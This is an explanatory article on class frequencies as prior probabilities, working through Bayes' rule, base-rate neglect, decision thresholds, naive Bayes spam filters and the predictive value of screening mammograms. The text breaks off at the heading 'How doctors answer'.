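# Class frequencies as prior probabilities in Bayesian classification

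## How class frequency and evidence combine in a prediction

Classification is the task of deciding which class a new case belongs to, such as whether an email is spam or whether a patient has a disease. The decision depends on how common each class is and how often the evidence in the case, such as a word in the email or a shadow on an X-ray, occurs in each class. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, combines this information into a probability for each class.

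The base rate of a class is the share of a population that belongs to it. For a disease, doctors call this the prevalence. People usually find the base rate by counting past cases, then use it as the prior probability, or prior, which is the probability they give to the class before they consider the evidence about a particular case. A base rate is a fact about some population, so it can be a bad prior for the case at hand even if the past cases were counted correctly.

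### Bayes' rule as a probability and as odds

Suppose that a file holds 1,000 past cases, 100 of them in class A and 900 in class B. A certain sign appears in 80% of the A cases and in 20% of the B cases. The sign could be anything one can check: a word, a symptom, a test score above some line. In counts, the file looks like this:

| | Sign present | Sign absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
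| Class B | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

A new case from the same source has the sign. Of the 260 past cases with the sign, 80 belong to A, so the probability that the new case belongs to A is 80/260, or about 31%. The case is more likely to belong to B, even though the sign is four times as common in A, because B is so much larger that a fifth of its cases outnumber four fifths of A's.

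Bayes' rule does the same sum with proportions in place of counts:

P(A | sign) = P(A) × P(sign | A) / (P(A) × P(sign | A) + P(B) × P(sign | B))

The vertical bar means "given". P(A) is the prior. P(sign | A) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing the evidence if the case belongs to A. The result, P(A | sign), is the posterior, the probability of the class after combining the prior with the evidence. With the numbers from the file, the posterior is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), which is again 31%. The denominator is the share of all cases that have the sign, 26%.

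The rule is easier to use in odds. Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. In this form the whole rule is one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the likelihood of the evidence under one class divided by its likelihood under the other, and it measures how strongly the evidence favours the first class. For a case with the sign, the ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. Multiplying the prior odds for A, 1 to 9, by 4 gives posterior odds of 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. This multiplication works only on odds, since multiplying a probability of 50% by 4 would give 200%. For a case without the sign, the ratio is 20% divided by 80%, or one quarter, which lowers the odds to 1 to 36, a probability of about 2.7%.

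Since the prior and the evidence are now separate factors, one can change the prior without changing the evidence. If A made up half the population, the prior odds would be 1 to 1 and the same sign would give a posterior of 80%. If A made up 1%, the posterior would be 4%. Vrieze (2016) makes a similar comparison in *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of lecture slides on psychological diagnosis, using two clinics that give the same test. The test is positive for 87.5% of patients who have the disorder and 10% of those who do not, so its likelihood ratio is 8.75. A patient who tests positive has an 8% probability of having the disorder in a clinic where 1% of patients have it, and a 74% probability in a clinic where 25% do.

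In *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1973) listed "Forgetting Bayes' Theorem" among the faults of reasoning at psychiatric staff meetings. When the prior is extremely low, he wrote, "you don't get very much mileage out of a moderately strong sign". When the prior is extremely high, the sign helps but is hardly needed. The sign in the example would raise a prior of 90% to 97%, which would change few decisions.

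### More classes and more signs

With several classes the rule keeps its shape. For each class, multiply the prior by the likelihood; then divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the posteriors add up to one:

P(class k | sign) = P(k) × P(sign | k) / (sum of the same product over all classes)

Suppose that B consists of two classes, C with 600 cases and D with 300, and that the sign appears in 10% of C and 40% of D. That gives 60 cases with the sign in C and 120 in D, the same total of 180 as before. Of the 260 cases with the sign, 31% belong to A, 23% to C and 46% to D. D is therefore the most probable class, although A fits the evidence best. The sign is half as likely in D as in A, but D has three times as many cases.

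Several signs can be combined by multiplying the odds by each sign's likelihood ratio, as long as the signs are independent within each class. This means that among A cases, and likewise among B cases, having one sign makes the other neither more nor less likely. In the clinic with the 25% base rate, Vrieze adds a second test with a likelihood ratio of 14, and two positive results bring the odds to about 41 to 1, or 98%. Vrieze also warns that independent tests are rare. In an extreme case, if somebody enters the sign from the example twice under two names, the multiplication gives odds of 1/9 × 4 × 4, or 64%, even though the second entry adds no information and the probability should still be 31%. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, also object to counting the same information twice, and recommend statistical rules that weight each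 item by what it adds to the others.

### Which measures move with the base rate

Doctors and engineers judge a test or classifier by several ratios, all calculated from the same four counts. Here the sign serves as a test that flags a case as A. Sensitivity is the share of members of A that the test flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags (180 of 900, or 20%). Many authors give its complement, specificity, which is 80% here. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that belong to A (80 of 260, or 31%), which is the same quantity as the posterior probability of A given the sign.

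Sensitivity and the false positive rate each stay within one row of the table. Double the number of A cases and both the 80 and the 100 double, so their ratio stays put. The positive predictive value mixes the two rows, and a change in the size of either row changes it. Kallner (2017), in *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide for hospital laboratories, accordingly treats sensitivity and specificity as constants of a measuring system and predictive values as valid only in the group of patients that supplied them. Here is the example at three base rates, with the two likelihoods fixed:

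| Per 1,000 cases | A is 1% | A is 10% | A is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio of the sign | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Positive predictive value | 4% | 31% | 80% |
| Probability of A without the sign | 0.3% | 2.7% | 20% |
| Errors if one follows the sign | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Errors if one always guesses the commoner class | 10 | 100 | 500 |

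The first three rows are assumed to stay constant, but this may not hold. For example, a treadmill stress test has a different sensitivity in patients with severe disease of three coronary arteries than in patients with mild disease of one. If a new population has fewer members of A and their cases are also milder, the likelihoods change along with the base rate, and correcting only the prior will leave the posterior wrong.

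Accuracy, the share of all cases that the test gets right, is 80% in every column because sensitivity and specificity are equal in this example. In general, accuracy is an average of the two weighted by class size, so it is closer to the figure for the more common class. Another popular summary is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen member of the class above a randomly chosen non-member. Because it compares one case from each class, it does not depend on the base rate. In *Dangerous predictions*, a doctoral thesis on forecasts of violence, Bokhari (2014) criticises the reliance on AUC where the predicted behaviour is rare and asks for more attention to predictive values. The example supports this criticism, since its AUC is 0.8 in all three columns while the positive predictive value falls from 80% to 4%.

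A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 30% should belong to the class. A program that assigns 31% to every case with the sign and 2.7% to every case without it is calibrated on the file of 1,000, since 80 of the 260 cases with the sign and 20 of the 740 without it belong to A. If the same program is used where A makes up 1% of cases, only 4% of the cases assigned 31% will belong to A. Calibration therefore depends on the base rate, as predictive value does. Calibration alone is also of limited value. A program that assigned 10% to every case, with or without the sign, would be perfectly calibrated on the file but would not distinguish between cases at all.

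### From a probability to a decision

Acting on a posterior probability requires a decision threshold, above which a case is treated as a member of the class. A threshold of one half is right only if the two possible errors are equally bad. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle of predicting the class with the lowest expected cost, calculated using the probability of each class given the case.

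For two classes the threshold follows in a few lines. Let p be the posterior for A, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If one calls the case A, one is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. If one calls it B, the expected cost is p × the cost of a false negative. Calling it A is cheaper when the first product is smaller than the second, which happens when

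p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If missing an A is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for predicting A is 1/10. The classifier therefore predicts A for the case with the sign, which has a 31% probability of being an A, even though it is more likely to be a B. Only the ratio of the costs matters, because multiplying every cost by the same positive number changes no decision (lecture slides, LMU Munich).

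In Vrieze's umbrella example, getting wet is 47 units more annoying than staying dry with the umbrella, and carrying it on a dry day is 15 units more annoying than leaving it at home. Carrying the umbrella is therefore the better choice when the probability of rain exceeds 15/62, about 24%. If it rains on 30% of days and there is no other evidence, one should carry it (expected cost 10.5, against 14.1 for leaving it). In another example from the same slides, a clinician decides whether to hospitalise a patient at risk of suicide, with a base rate of 1%. Under one made-up set of costs, 100 for a needless admission and 225 for a death, sending the patient home has the lower expected cost. Under another, 1 and 1,000, admission does, although the probability is unchanged. The formula does not determine whose costs to count or how to measure them, and Vrieze leaves those questions to the class.

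Real thresholds can be low. Swets and colleagues describe a radiologist who calls for further examination when the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5%. In their illustration, this radiologist finds 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarms 20 of every 100 women without cancer. With a threshold of 2%, the radiologist would find 95 of every 100 cancers but falsely alarm 50 of every 100 women without cancer. By the formula above, a 5% threshold makes sense if a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 2% threshold if it is 49 times as bad.

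Swets and colleagues also write that the threshold should become more lenient as the condition becomes more common, which seems to clash with a formula that contains nothing but costs. The difference lies in the scale. Their general model sets the threshold on the raw evidence, for example on the pressure in an eye when the question is glaucoma. The formula sets it on the posterior, where the base rate has already done its work. Rewritten for the evidence, the rule is to call a case A when

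likelihood ratio > odds against A × (cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative)

A moderately raised eye pressure is enough to predict glaucoma in a clinic where most patients have the disease, but not in mass screening of people without symptoms, few of whom have it.

### When the constant guess does better

When the two costs are equal, the last formula gives a result that clinical psychologists have known since the 1950s. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) asked when a psychological test is worth giving. A clinician who knows only the base rates can be right very often by giving every patient the most common diagnosis. Meehl and Rosen therefore considered a test efficient only if it led to more correct decisions than the base rates alone. They could not judge most published tests by this standard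 because their developers almost never reported base rates.

Let A be the rarer class. Always guessing B misclassifies every member of A. Guessing A when the sign is present and B otherwise removes the errors on A cases with the sign but adds an error for every B case with it. This reduces total errors only if A cases with the sign outnumber B cases with the sign, or equivalently, only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against A. Bokhari discusses three equivalent versions of this condition: one from Meehl and Rosen, one that Robyn Dawes published in 1962, and one from Bokhari and Lawrence Hubert that is easier to compute.

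In the example, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the odds against A are 9 to 1, so predicting from the sign produces more errors than the constant guess. The sign gives 200 errors (180 false alarms and 20 misses), while the constant guess gives 100. The sign begins to give fewer errors than the constant guess once A makes up more than 20% of cases, where the odds against it fall below 4 to 1. Accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure of quality, since the constant guess is right 90% of the time but identifies no members of A.

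Vrieze shows the reversal with published results for the F scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The scale counts answers that few people give. With a cut-off score of 90, it identifies every true case and correctly rules out 68% of the others. When 45% of the people tested belong to the target group, the scale is right 82% of the time, while always guessing the more common class is right 55% of the time. When 16% belong, the scale is right 74% of the time and the constant guess 84%. At this lower base rate, raising the cut-off to 100 makes the scale as accurate as the constant guess, because it still identifies every case and now rules out 81% of the non-cases. This tie is consistent with the condition, since the likelihood ratio is 1/0.19 and the odds against a case are 84 to 16, both about 5.3.

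The sign in the example is still informative: cases with it have a 31% chance of belonging to A, and cases without it have a 2.7% chance. Always guessing B is better than following the sign when the two errors are equally bad. But once a miss is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for predicting A falls below 31%, and following the sign becomes better. If a miss is nine times as bad, following the sign gives a total loss of 360 units per 1,000 cases (180 false alarms at 1 each, plus 20 misses at 9 each), compared with 900 for always guessing B or always guessing A.

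In *Clinical (In)Efficiency in the Prediction of Dangerous Behavior*, Bokhari (2023) examines forecasts of violence that American courts and parole boards use, in some states even when deciding whether to execute someone. Bokhari concludes that neither clinicians nor statistical instruments are nearly accurate enough to justify routine use.

### Four errors in the prior

Base-rate neglect means giving the prior less weight than Bayes' rule requires, possibly none. An exponent w on the prior odds can represent the degree of neglect, so that the judged odds are (prior odds)^w × likelihood ratio. With w = 1, the example gives the correct 31%. With w = ½, it gives 57%. With w = 0, it gives 80%, as if both classes were equally common.

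Mistaking a conditional probability for its reverse is a common way to leave out the prior. Petersen calls this the confusion of the inverse in *Prediction*, a chapter of an open textbook on psychological assessment. In Petersen's example, 0.3% of people have HIV, 95% of those who have it test positive, and 1% of all people test positive. Out of 100,000 people, 1,000 test positive and 285 of those have the virus, so the probability of having HIV after a positive test is 28.5%. Somebody who confuses the two directions will say 95%. The two probabilities are equal only if the class (here, people with HIV) and the sign (a positive test) are equally common. According to the abstract of *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had noticed that their colleagues tended to mistake a sign's sensitivity for its predictive accuracy.

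Ignoring the prior is one of four errors, and the other three can affect someone who applies Bayes' rule correctly. The second is misestimating the base rate. A clerk who looks at only 20 of the past cases and happens to find four from A will use a prior of 20% and arrive at a posterior of 50%. *Medical student syndrome* calls both errors, leaving the prior out and using an inaccurate one, base-rate neglect. It is better to separate them, because the clerk gave the prior its full weight and needs a larger sample (or some smoothing of a small one), while better counts would not help a person who ignores the prior.

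The third error is to take the class frequency from the wrong group of past cases, known as the reference class. Choosing the right group can be hard. Suppose that half the patients at a specialised clinic belong to A, but only one in ten of a family doctor's patients do. If the doctor uses the clinic's figure, a patient with the sign will seem to have an 80% probability of belonging to A, when the correct probability is 31%. *MMSE in primary care practice* describes this problem with the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking that performs well in specialist settings. Fewer of a family doctor's patients have cognitive impairment, so a positive result there is less often right. The article adds that negative results also become less trustworthy, but a lower base rate cannot cause that. With fixed likelihoods, it makes negative results more reliable, as the row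 for cases without the sign in the table above confirms.

The fourth error is to keep using a base rate after it has changed, even if it was counted correctly and in the right group at the time. If A falls from 10% to 1% of cases while the sign stays as common as before within each class, the old prior still gives A a probability of 31% when the sign is present, but the correct probability is 4%. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change label shift.

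Any of these errors can produce the same wrong posterior. In the example, an answer of 80% could come from a person who never thought about the prior, from the family doctor using the clinic's figure, or from somebody using old records from when half of all cases were A. Identifying the error requires knowing what prior the person used, and where and when the cases behind it were counted.

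## A spam filter that counts its past mail

A spam filter can apply the odds form of Bayes' rule to many signs at once, mostly words. It estimates both the prior and the likelihoods from mail that somebody has already sorted. The simplest such filter is a naive Bayes classifier, called "naive" because it treats the words as independent within each class.

### From counted mail to a probability

Suppose that a user has sorted 1,000 messages into 400 spam and 600 good ones. The program first counts the classes, which gives a prior of 40% for spam, or odds of 2 to 3. It then counts how many messages in each class contain each word:

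| Word | In spam | In good mail | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| invoice | 80 of 400 (20%) | 30 of 600 (5%) | 4 |
| meeting | 8 of 400 (2%) | 60 of 600 (10%) | 0.2 |

A new message contains both words. Bayes' rule uses the shares of spam and of good mail that contain this combination. These shares could be counted directly for two words, but a filter that checks 500 words has 2^500 possible combinations, far more than the number of messages in any mailbox. With the independence assumption, 500 counts per class are enough. The estimated share with both words is 20% × 2%, or 0.4%, for spam and 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, for good mail. The posterior odds of spam are 2/3 × 4 × 0.2, or 0.53, which corresponds to a probability of 35%.

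Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product of hundreds of small probabilities exceeds the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, as a UMass course exercise warns its students. The rule becomes

log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the words' log likelihood ratios

For the example, with natural logarithms, this is −0.41 + 1.39 − 1.61 = −0.63. A negative total means the message is more likely to be good. If spam made up 80% of the mail, the first term would be 1.39 instead of −0.41 and the total would be positive. The message would then have a 76% probability of being spam, and a filter with a threshold of one half would block it.

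Some versions also take into account the words a message lacks. "Meeting" is absent from 98% of spam and 90% of good mail, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 1.09. For a message with "invoice" but not "meeting", this raises the probability of spam from 73% to 74%.

### How far to trust a counted prior

The prior of 40% is an estimate. If the 1,000 messages are independent draws from a stream with a fixed share of spam, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), about 1.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from 37% to 43%. Over that range, the posterior for the message with both words moves only from 32% to 38%. A user who had sorted 20 messages and found 8 spam would also estimate 40%, but with an interval from 19% to 61%. The posterior could then range from 15% to 56%, so the user could not be sure which class was more likely.

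Small counts cause the most trouble when a class has not appeared at all. If a user finds no spam in 50 messages and sets the prior to zero, the filter will never block anything, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. Pierre-Simon Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession avoids this by adding one imaginary case of each class. For k spam messages out of n, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 1/52, or 1.9%.

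Laplace's rule is a special case of a method that starts from a Beta distribution, a curve with two parameters, a and b, that describes how plausible each possible share of spam is before counting. After k spam in n messages, the curve is again a Beta distribution, and its mean is

(k + a)/(n + a + b)

The parameters a and b work like counts of imaginary spam and good messages. Laplace's rule sets both to 1, which treats every spam share from 0 to 100% as equally plausible initially. Under this rule, after 50 messages without spam, there is a 95% probability that the true share is below 5.7%. Someone who expected 40% spam and gave that expectation the weight of ten messages would set a = 4 and b = 6, and would estimate the share after the same 50 messages as 4/60, or 6.7%. With 400 spam in 1,000 messages, both choices give 40%.

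Smoothing pulls the estimate towards a/(a + b), so it helps only if that is a sensible value. The clerk in the previous section found 4 members of class A among 20 cases when the true share was 10%. Laplace's rule would move the clerk's estimate from 20% to 23%, further from the truth, because it pulls towards one half. With a = 1 and b = 9, the estimate would be 17%.

Word counts need smoothing even more than class counts, because most words are rare and a single word with a zero count can outweigh the rest of a message. Rennie, Shih and colleagues (2003), in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers*, follow the common practice of adding one imaginary occurrence of every word to every class. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, applies the Beta formula to each word's probability of indicating spam and suggests a starting value of one half with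 the weight of one message, so a word that has appeared once, in a spam message, gets a probability of 75% instead of 100%.

### When the prior matters

Moving the prior from 40% to 80% multiplies the odds by 6, only a little more than the word "invoice" does. If a message contains ten independent words that are each twice as common in spam as in good mail, they multiply the odds by 1,024. The posterior is then above 99.8% with either prior, and even a prior of 1% gives 91%. Rennie and colleagues found that the word probabilities tended to overpower the class probabilities, and for simplicity gave every class the same prior.

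The prior matters much more when a message contains few words the filter has seen, or when the words nearly cancel out, as "invoice" and "meeting" do. It can also dominate when the filter has had little training. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, trained a filter on varying amounts of mail, of which about 17% was spam. With the smallest amounts, it did unexpectedly well on a measure that heavily penalised blocking good mail. They attribute this to the filter's tendency to put every message in the more common class, good mail, so it blocked nothing.

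### Counting the same evidence twice

Words in real messages are not independent. Suppose every message contains either both "invoice" and "attached" or neither. A naive Bayes filter still multiplies the odds of spam by 4 for each word. The odds for the message in the example become 2/3 × 4 × 4 × 0.2, or 2.13, and its probability of being spam rises from 35% to 68%.

The filter adds the log prior odds only once, even when it counts the same evidence several times. If all words came in pairs that always occurred together, the filter would add the log prior odds to twice the correct log likelihood ratio. With a threshold of one half, the decision depends only on the sign of the total, so the filter would make the same decisions if it counted the evidence correctly but gave the log prior odds half their proper weight. In the notation of the previous section, this is base-rate neglect with w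 = ½, even though the program has the right prior and uses the right formula.

Rennie and colleagues illustrate the problem with documents about Boston and San Francisco. "San" and "Francisco" nearly always occur together, so the classifier counts each mention of San Francisco twice. It therefore assigns a document that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times to the San Francisco class. They also tried to identify barley articles in a collection of Reuters news. The counted prior gave a log-odds term of −5.43, which corresponds to about one barley article in 230. In their most extreme case, a term of −94.6 gave fewer errors. That would mean odds of about 1 to 10^41, which cannot describe how common barley articles are. The number probably compensates for correlated words that push the total too far towards barley, so a prior tuned for accuracy may no longer be an estimate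 of the base rate.

Double counting also damages calibration. *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* reports that models with unrealistic independence assumptions push their probabilities towards 0 and 1. This makes the prior look less important than it is, because a posterior of 99.99% seems too high for any reasonable change in the class frequencies to matter. If the filter reached that figure by counting three or four independent facts fifteen times, the prior should still matter.

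### A counted prior and a very high threshold

*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described one of the first Bayesian filters. It kept the prior separate from the costs of error. The filter used the 500 features most informative about the class, chosen from words, about 35 phrases such as "be over 21", and about 20 other properties, such as whether the sender's address ended in ".edu". It classified a message as junk only if the posterior exceeded 99.9%. As Androutsopoulos and colleagues point out, this threshold amounts to treating one blocked good message as equally bad as 999 junk messages let through.

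The main collection contained 1,789 messages, 88% of them junk. The filter trained on the earlier messages and classified the last 251, catching 98.3% of the junk without blocking any good mail. But 88% was a poor estimate of the share of junk in incoming mail, because the users had read and deleted many good messages before the researchers collected the rest. The prior was therefore based on the wrong reference class, stored mail instead of incoming mail.

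Sahami and colleagues recognised that stored mail was an unrealistic test, and also tried the filter on all the mail one user received in a week. Only 45 of the 222 messages (20%) were junk. The difference in priors matters even with such a strict threshold, because blocking a message takes a likelihood ratio of about 134 when the prior is 88% and about 3,900 when it is 20%.

For the live test, the filter trained on 2,593 messages from the same user's previous year. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and blocked 3 good ones. Two of these were news stories, and the third began "Check out this spam..." and then quoted a piece of junk mail in full. The researchers considered these losses unimportant and the filter ready for practical use. But the probabilities were clearly too extreme. If they had been calibrated, the 99.9% threshold would have meant that fewer than 1 in 1,000 blocked messages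 were good, but 3 of 39 were. The threshold was in effect a strict cut-off on a score. The researchers doubted that the probabilities were accurate, because of the independence assumption, but found the threshold reasonable when they looked at the values.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested a similar filter, using only words, on 481 spam messages and 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list. In its basic form, with the 99.9% threshold, it caught 74% of the spam and blocked about two good messages. If blocking one good message counts as much as missing 999 spam messages, those two mistakes made the filter more than four times as bad as no filter. One setting blocked no good mail and did better than no filter, but they doubted that a user could find such a setting in advance. They concluded that the filter was not safe if it deleted what it blocked, but was useful if blocking did less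 harm, for example if the sender was asked to resend the message to a private address.

### Graham's filter without a counted prior

The programmer Paul Graham made Bayesian filtering popular with a simpler design. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, started with about 4,000 spam and 4,000 good messages and gave each word a spam probability: its rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and good mail. For a new message, the program took the 15 words whose probabilities were furthest from one half and combined them. For two words with probabilities a and b, the formula is

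ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

In the example, "invoice" has a spam probability of 0.20/0.25, or 80%, and "meeting" has 0.02/0.12, or 17%. The formula combines these into 44%, which is what naive Bayes gives when half of all mail is spam. The actual share of spam, whether 40% or 80%, does not affect the result.

Peters (2002) derived this condition in a message to a Python developers' mailing list, showing that the formula agrees with naive Bayes only if the two classes are equally common. Graham explains the formula in *Probability* with an example that also shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose that 60% of people over seven feet tall are basketball players, and so are 72% of people carrying a basketball. For a very tall person with a basketball, the formula gives 79.4%. But if only one person in 1,000 is a player, both percentages already include that low prior, and the formula counts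 it twice. If the two signs are independent within each class, the correct answer is above 99.9%. The spam filter avoids this mistake because it calculates each word's probability from the rates within the two classes, as if they were equally common. For the same reason, unequal numbers of spam and good messages in the training mail do not make the filter use the real prior.

Graham also doubled every word count from good mail, to reduce the risk of blocking it. The doubling applies to each word separately, so its effect varies from message to message and corresponds to no particular prior or cost. It is therefore not quite equivalent to correcting for an inbox with twice as much good mail as spam, as Peters suspected, or to treating a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative, as Fawcett interprets it in *"In vivo" spam filtering*. In the two-word example, the doubling halves both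 likelihood ratios and lowers the result from 44% to 17%, while a single prior of 1 to 2 would lower it only to 29%. With 15 words, it can divide the odds of spam by as much as 2^15, or 32,768, although it has less effect on words whose probabilities are already at the program's limits of 1% and 99%.

In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) explained that the filter omitted the prior because the share of spam in Graham's mail changed so much from day to day, and even hour to hour, that the overall ratio seemed worthless for prediction. Graham thought a prior would probably help where the share was consistently very high or very low, though one would need to track it by time of day. Robinson instead defends equal priors on the grounds that the amount of spam a recipient gets should not make a message easier or harder to block. That may be a reasonable policy, but it gives up the lower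 error rate an accurate prior would allow.

Leaving out the prior also changes what the output means. Graham argued that a Bayesian filter is better than one that adds up points because it "assigns an actual probability". Even if words were perfectly independent, the output would be an actual probability only for someone whose mail is half spam. In an inbox with 10% spam, a message that scores 90%, Graham's threshold, has a 50% probability of being spam. One of Graham's examples, a spam with words such as "madam" and "republic" but also "sorry" and "shortest", scored 90.27%, just enough to block it. If a third of the mail had been spam, including the prior would have lowered the score to 82% and let the message through.

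Such cases were rare, because few of Graham's messages scored near the middle. Peters (2002), in *Mozilla and summary of bayes calcs*, reported that about half of Graham's inbox was spam, so the equal prior was roughly right for his mail. Peters also briefly tried adding the class frequencies from the training mail and found no clear gain or loss.

Graham's filter at first missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked none of about 4,000 good ones. From that result, Laplace's rule gives an estimated false positive rate of 0.025%, and a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.075%. By January 2003, Graham had counted 5 false positives in about 7,740 good messages, or 0.06%. One was a message from Egypt written entirely in capitals. The filter had begun to treat capitalised words as separate signs, so it counted each one as new evidence that the message resembled a Nigerian scam.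 Graham recognised that the capitals were a single feature of the message. The low error rates do not show that ignoring the prior is better than counting it, since Graham and Sahami's group used different people's mail, different features and different amounts of training data.

### Changing mail and later filters

The share of spam varies a great deal. Fawcett cites research collections with anywhere from 16.6% to 88.2% spam, and estimates that the weekly share ranged from 67% to 99% in 2002. The weekly figures are rough, since they combine one person's spam with good mail that another person saved. Better evidence comes from a month of one user's mail, in which the daily share ranged from 32% to 90%. Over that range, the probability that the message with "invoice" and "meeting" is spam would rise from 27% to 88%. Fawcett concludes that "No fixed prior will be correct" and suggests, as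 one option, an average of recent shares that gives less weight to older ones. In a naive Bayes filter, this would change only one term of the sum.

Updating the prior is not enough when the words in the mail change too. Fawcett describes bursts of spam about Nigerian bank accounts and, in April 2003, about playing cards showing wanted Iraqis. Spammers also break up words with punctuation and add ordinary vocabulary to mislead filters. The likelihoods then go out of date along with the prior, so the filter needs newly sorted mail.

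Later filters changed how they combined the evidence from individual words. Robinson proposed two statistical tests based on the chi-square distribution, one sensitive to evidence of spam and the other to evidence of good mail. When a message contains strong evidence of both, the combined score is close to one half, and the program Spambayes marks the message as uncertain. A friend's message quoting spam, like the one Sahami's filter blocked, is a typical case. Robinson reports that this method agreed with human judgment more consistently than naive Bayes did, but its score is not a posterior probability and includes no class frequency. SpamAssassin, a widely used mail filter, adopted elements of Graham's and Robinson's methods and uses the result as one group of rules among many.

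## A positive mammogram: what doctors make of a rare disease

A doctor explaining a positive test result usually has only a rough idea of how common the disease is and how reliable the test is, whereas a spam filter's prior can be counted from sorted mail. Researchers have often studied the doctor's task through a problem about mammography, the X-ray examination used to screen women without symptoms for breast cancer. Most doctors who try the problem greatly overestimate the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer.

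### The problem in percentages and in counts

The physician David Eddy published the problem in 1982, and psychologists have since used it with slightly rounded numbers. Of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of the women with cancer and for 9.6% of the women without it. The task is to say how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer. Bayes' rule gives

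0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078

or 7.8%. The same calculation for 10,000 women looks like this:

| | Positive mammogram | Negative mammogram | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 950 | 8,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,030 women with a positive result have cancer. The mammogram is still informative, since a positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 8.3 and a negative one lowers the probability from 1% to 0.2%. But with this likelihood ratio, the prior must be above 10.7% for a positive result to make cancer more likely than not.

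Suppose instead that the women attend a clinic for families with a history of breast cancer, and that 5% of them have the disease. Of 10,000 such women, 400 have cancer and a positive mammogram, and 912 have a false alarm, so the predictive value is 30%. If only 0.3% have the disease, there are 24 true positives and 957 false alarms, and the predictive value is 2.4%. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?* describes a similar range for a real prenatal test. The chromosomal abnormalities it looks for affect about 1 in 1,000 fetuses of 20-year-old mothers and 1 in 38 of 42-year-old mothers. The test's predictive value rises from 2% in young mothers to 34% in a high-risk group, and both figures follow from the same likelihood ratio, about 19.

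These calculations keep the test's accuracy fixed, although *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that radiologists miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare among the images they read.

A particular woman's prior may also differ from the base rate for her age. Mandel (2014) points out in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* that the base rate for all 40-year-olds will understate her risk if she has several known risk factors. The ideal reference class would consist of women exactly like her, but no such group exists, so she has to start from an imperfect one and adjust.

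### Predictive values in current screening

The accuracy figures in the problem are realistic. *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, an overview of 28 systematic reviews, reports sensitivity of 55% to 91% and specificity of 84% to 97%. A woman with a positive screening mammogram is recalled for more imaging and sometimes a biopsy, so the predictive value is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer.

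Conant (2023), in *Mammographic Screening in Routine Practice*, compared screening at several American sites by ordinary digital mammography and by tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* compared German screening with and without AI support.

| | Recalls per 1,000 women | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Predictive value of a recall |
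|---|---|---|---|
| US, digital mammography | 103 | 4.5 | 4.3% |
| US, tomosynthesis | 89 | 5.3 | 5.9% |
| Germany, without AI | 38.3 | 5.7 | 14.9% |
| Germany, with AI | 37.4 | 6.7 | 17.9% |

The base rate explains little of the gap in predictive value between the two countries. With digital mammography, American radiologists recalled about 98 women without cancer for every 1,000 they screened, while German radiologists without AI recalled about 33. If the German radiologists had also recalled 98, their predictive value would have been 5.5%. The countries differ mainly in how suspicious an image has to look before a radiologist recalls the woman.

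Other European figures are also higher than the American ones. For first screenings in the Netherlands, *Applying the "positive predictive value–recall diagram" to monitor performance* gives yearly medians of 12% to 15% between 2010 and 2014. In England, Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level* reports 16,677 cancers among 68,664 referrals for further checks in 2023–24 (24%). A higher base rate may explain part of the difference. The English programme mainly screens women aged 50 to 70 and found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women in 2024/25, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). The true prevalence is somewhat higher, because this count excludes cancers that screening missed.

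### How doctors answer

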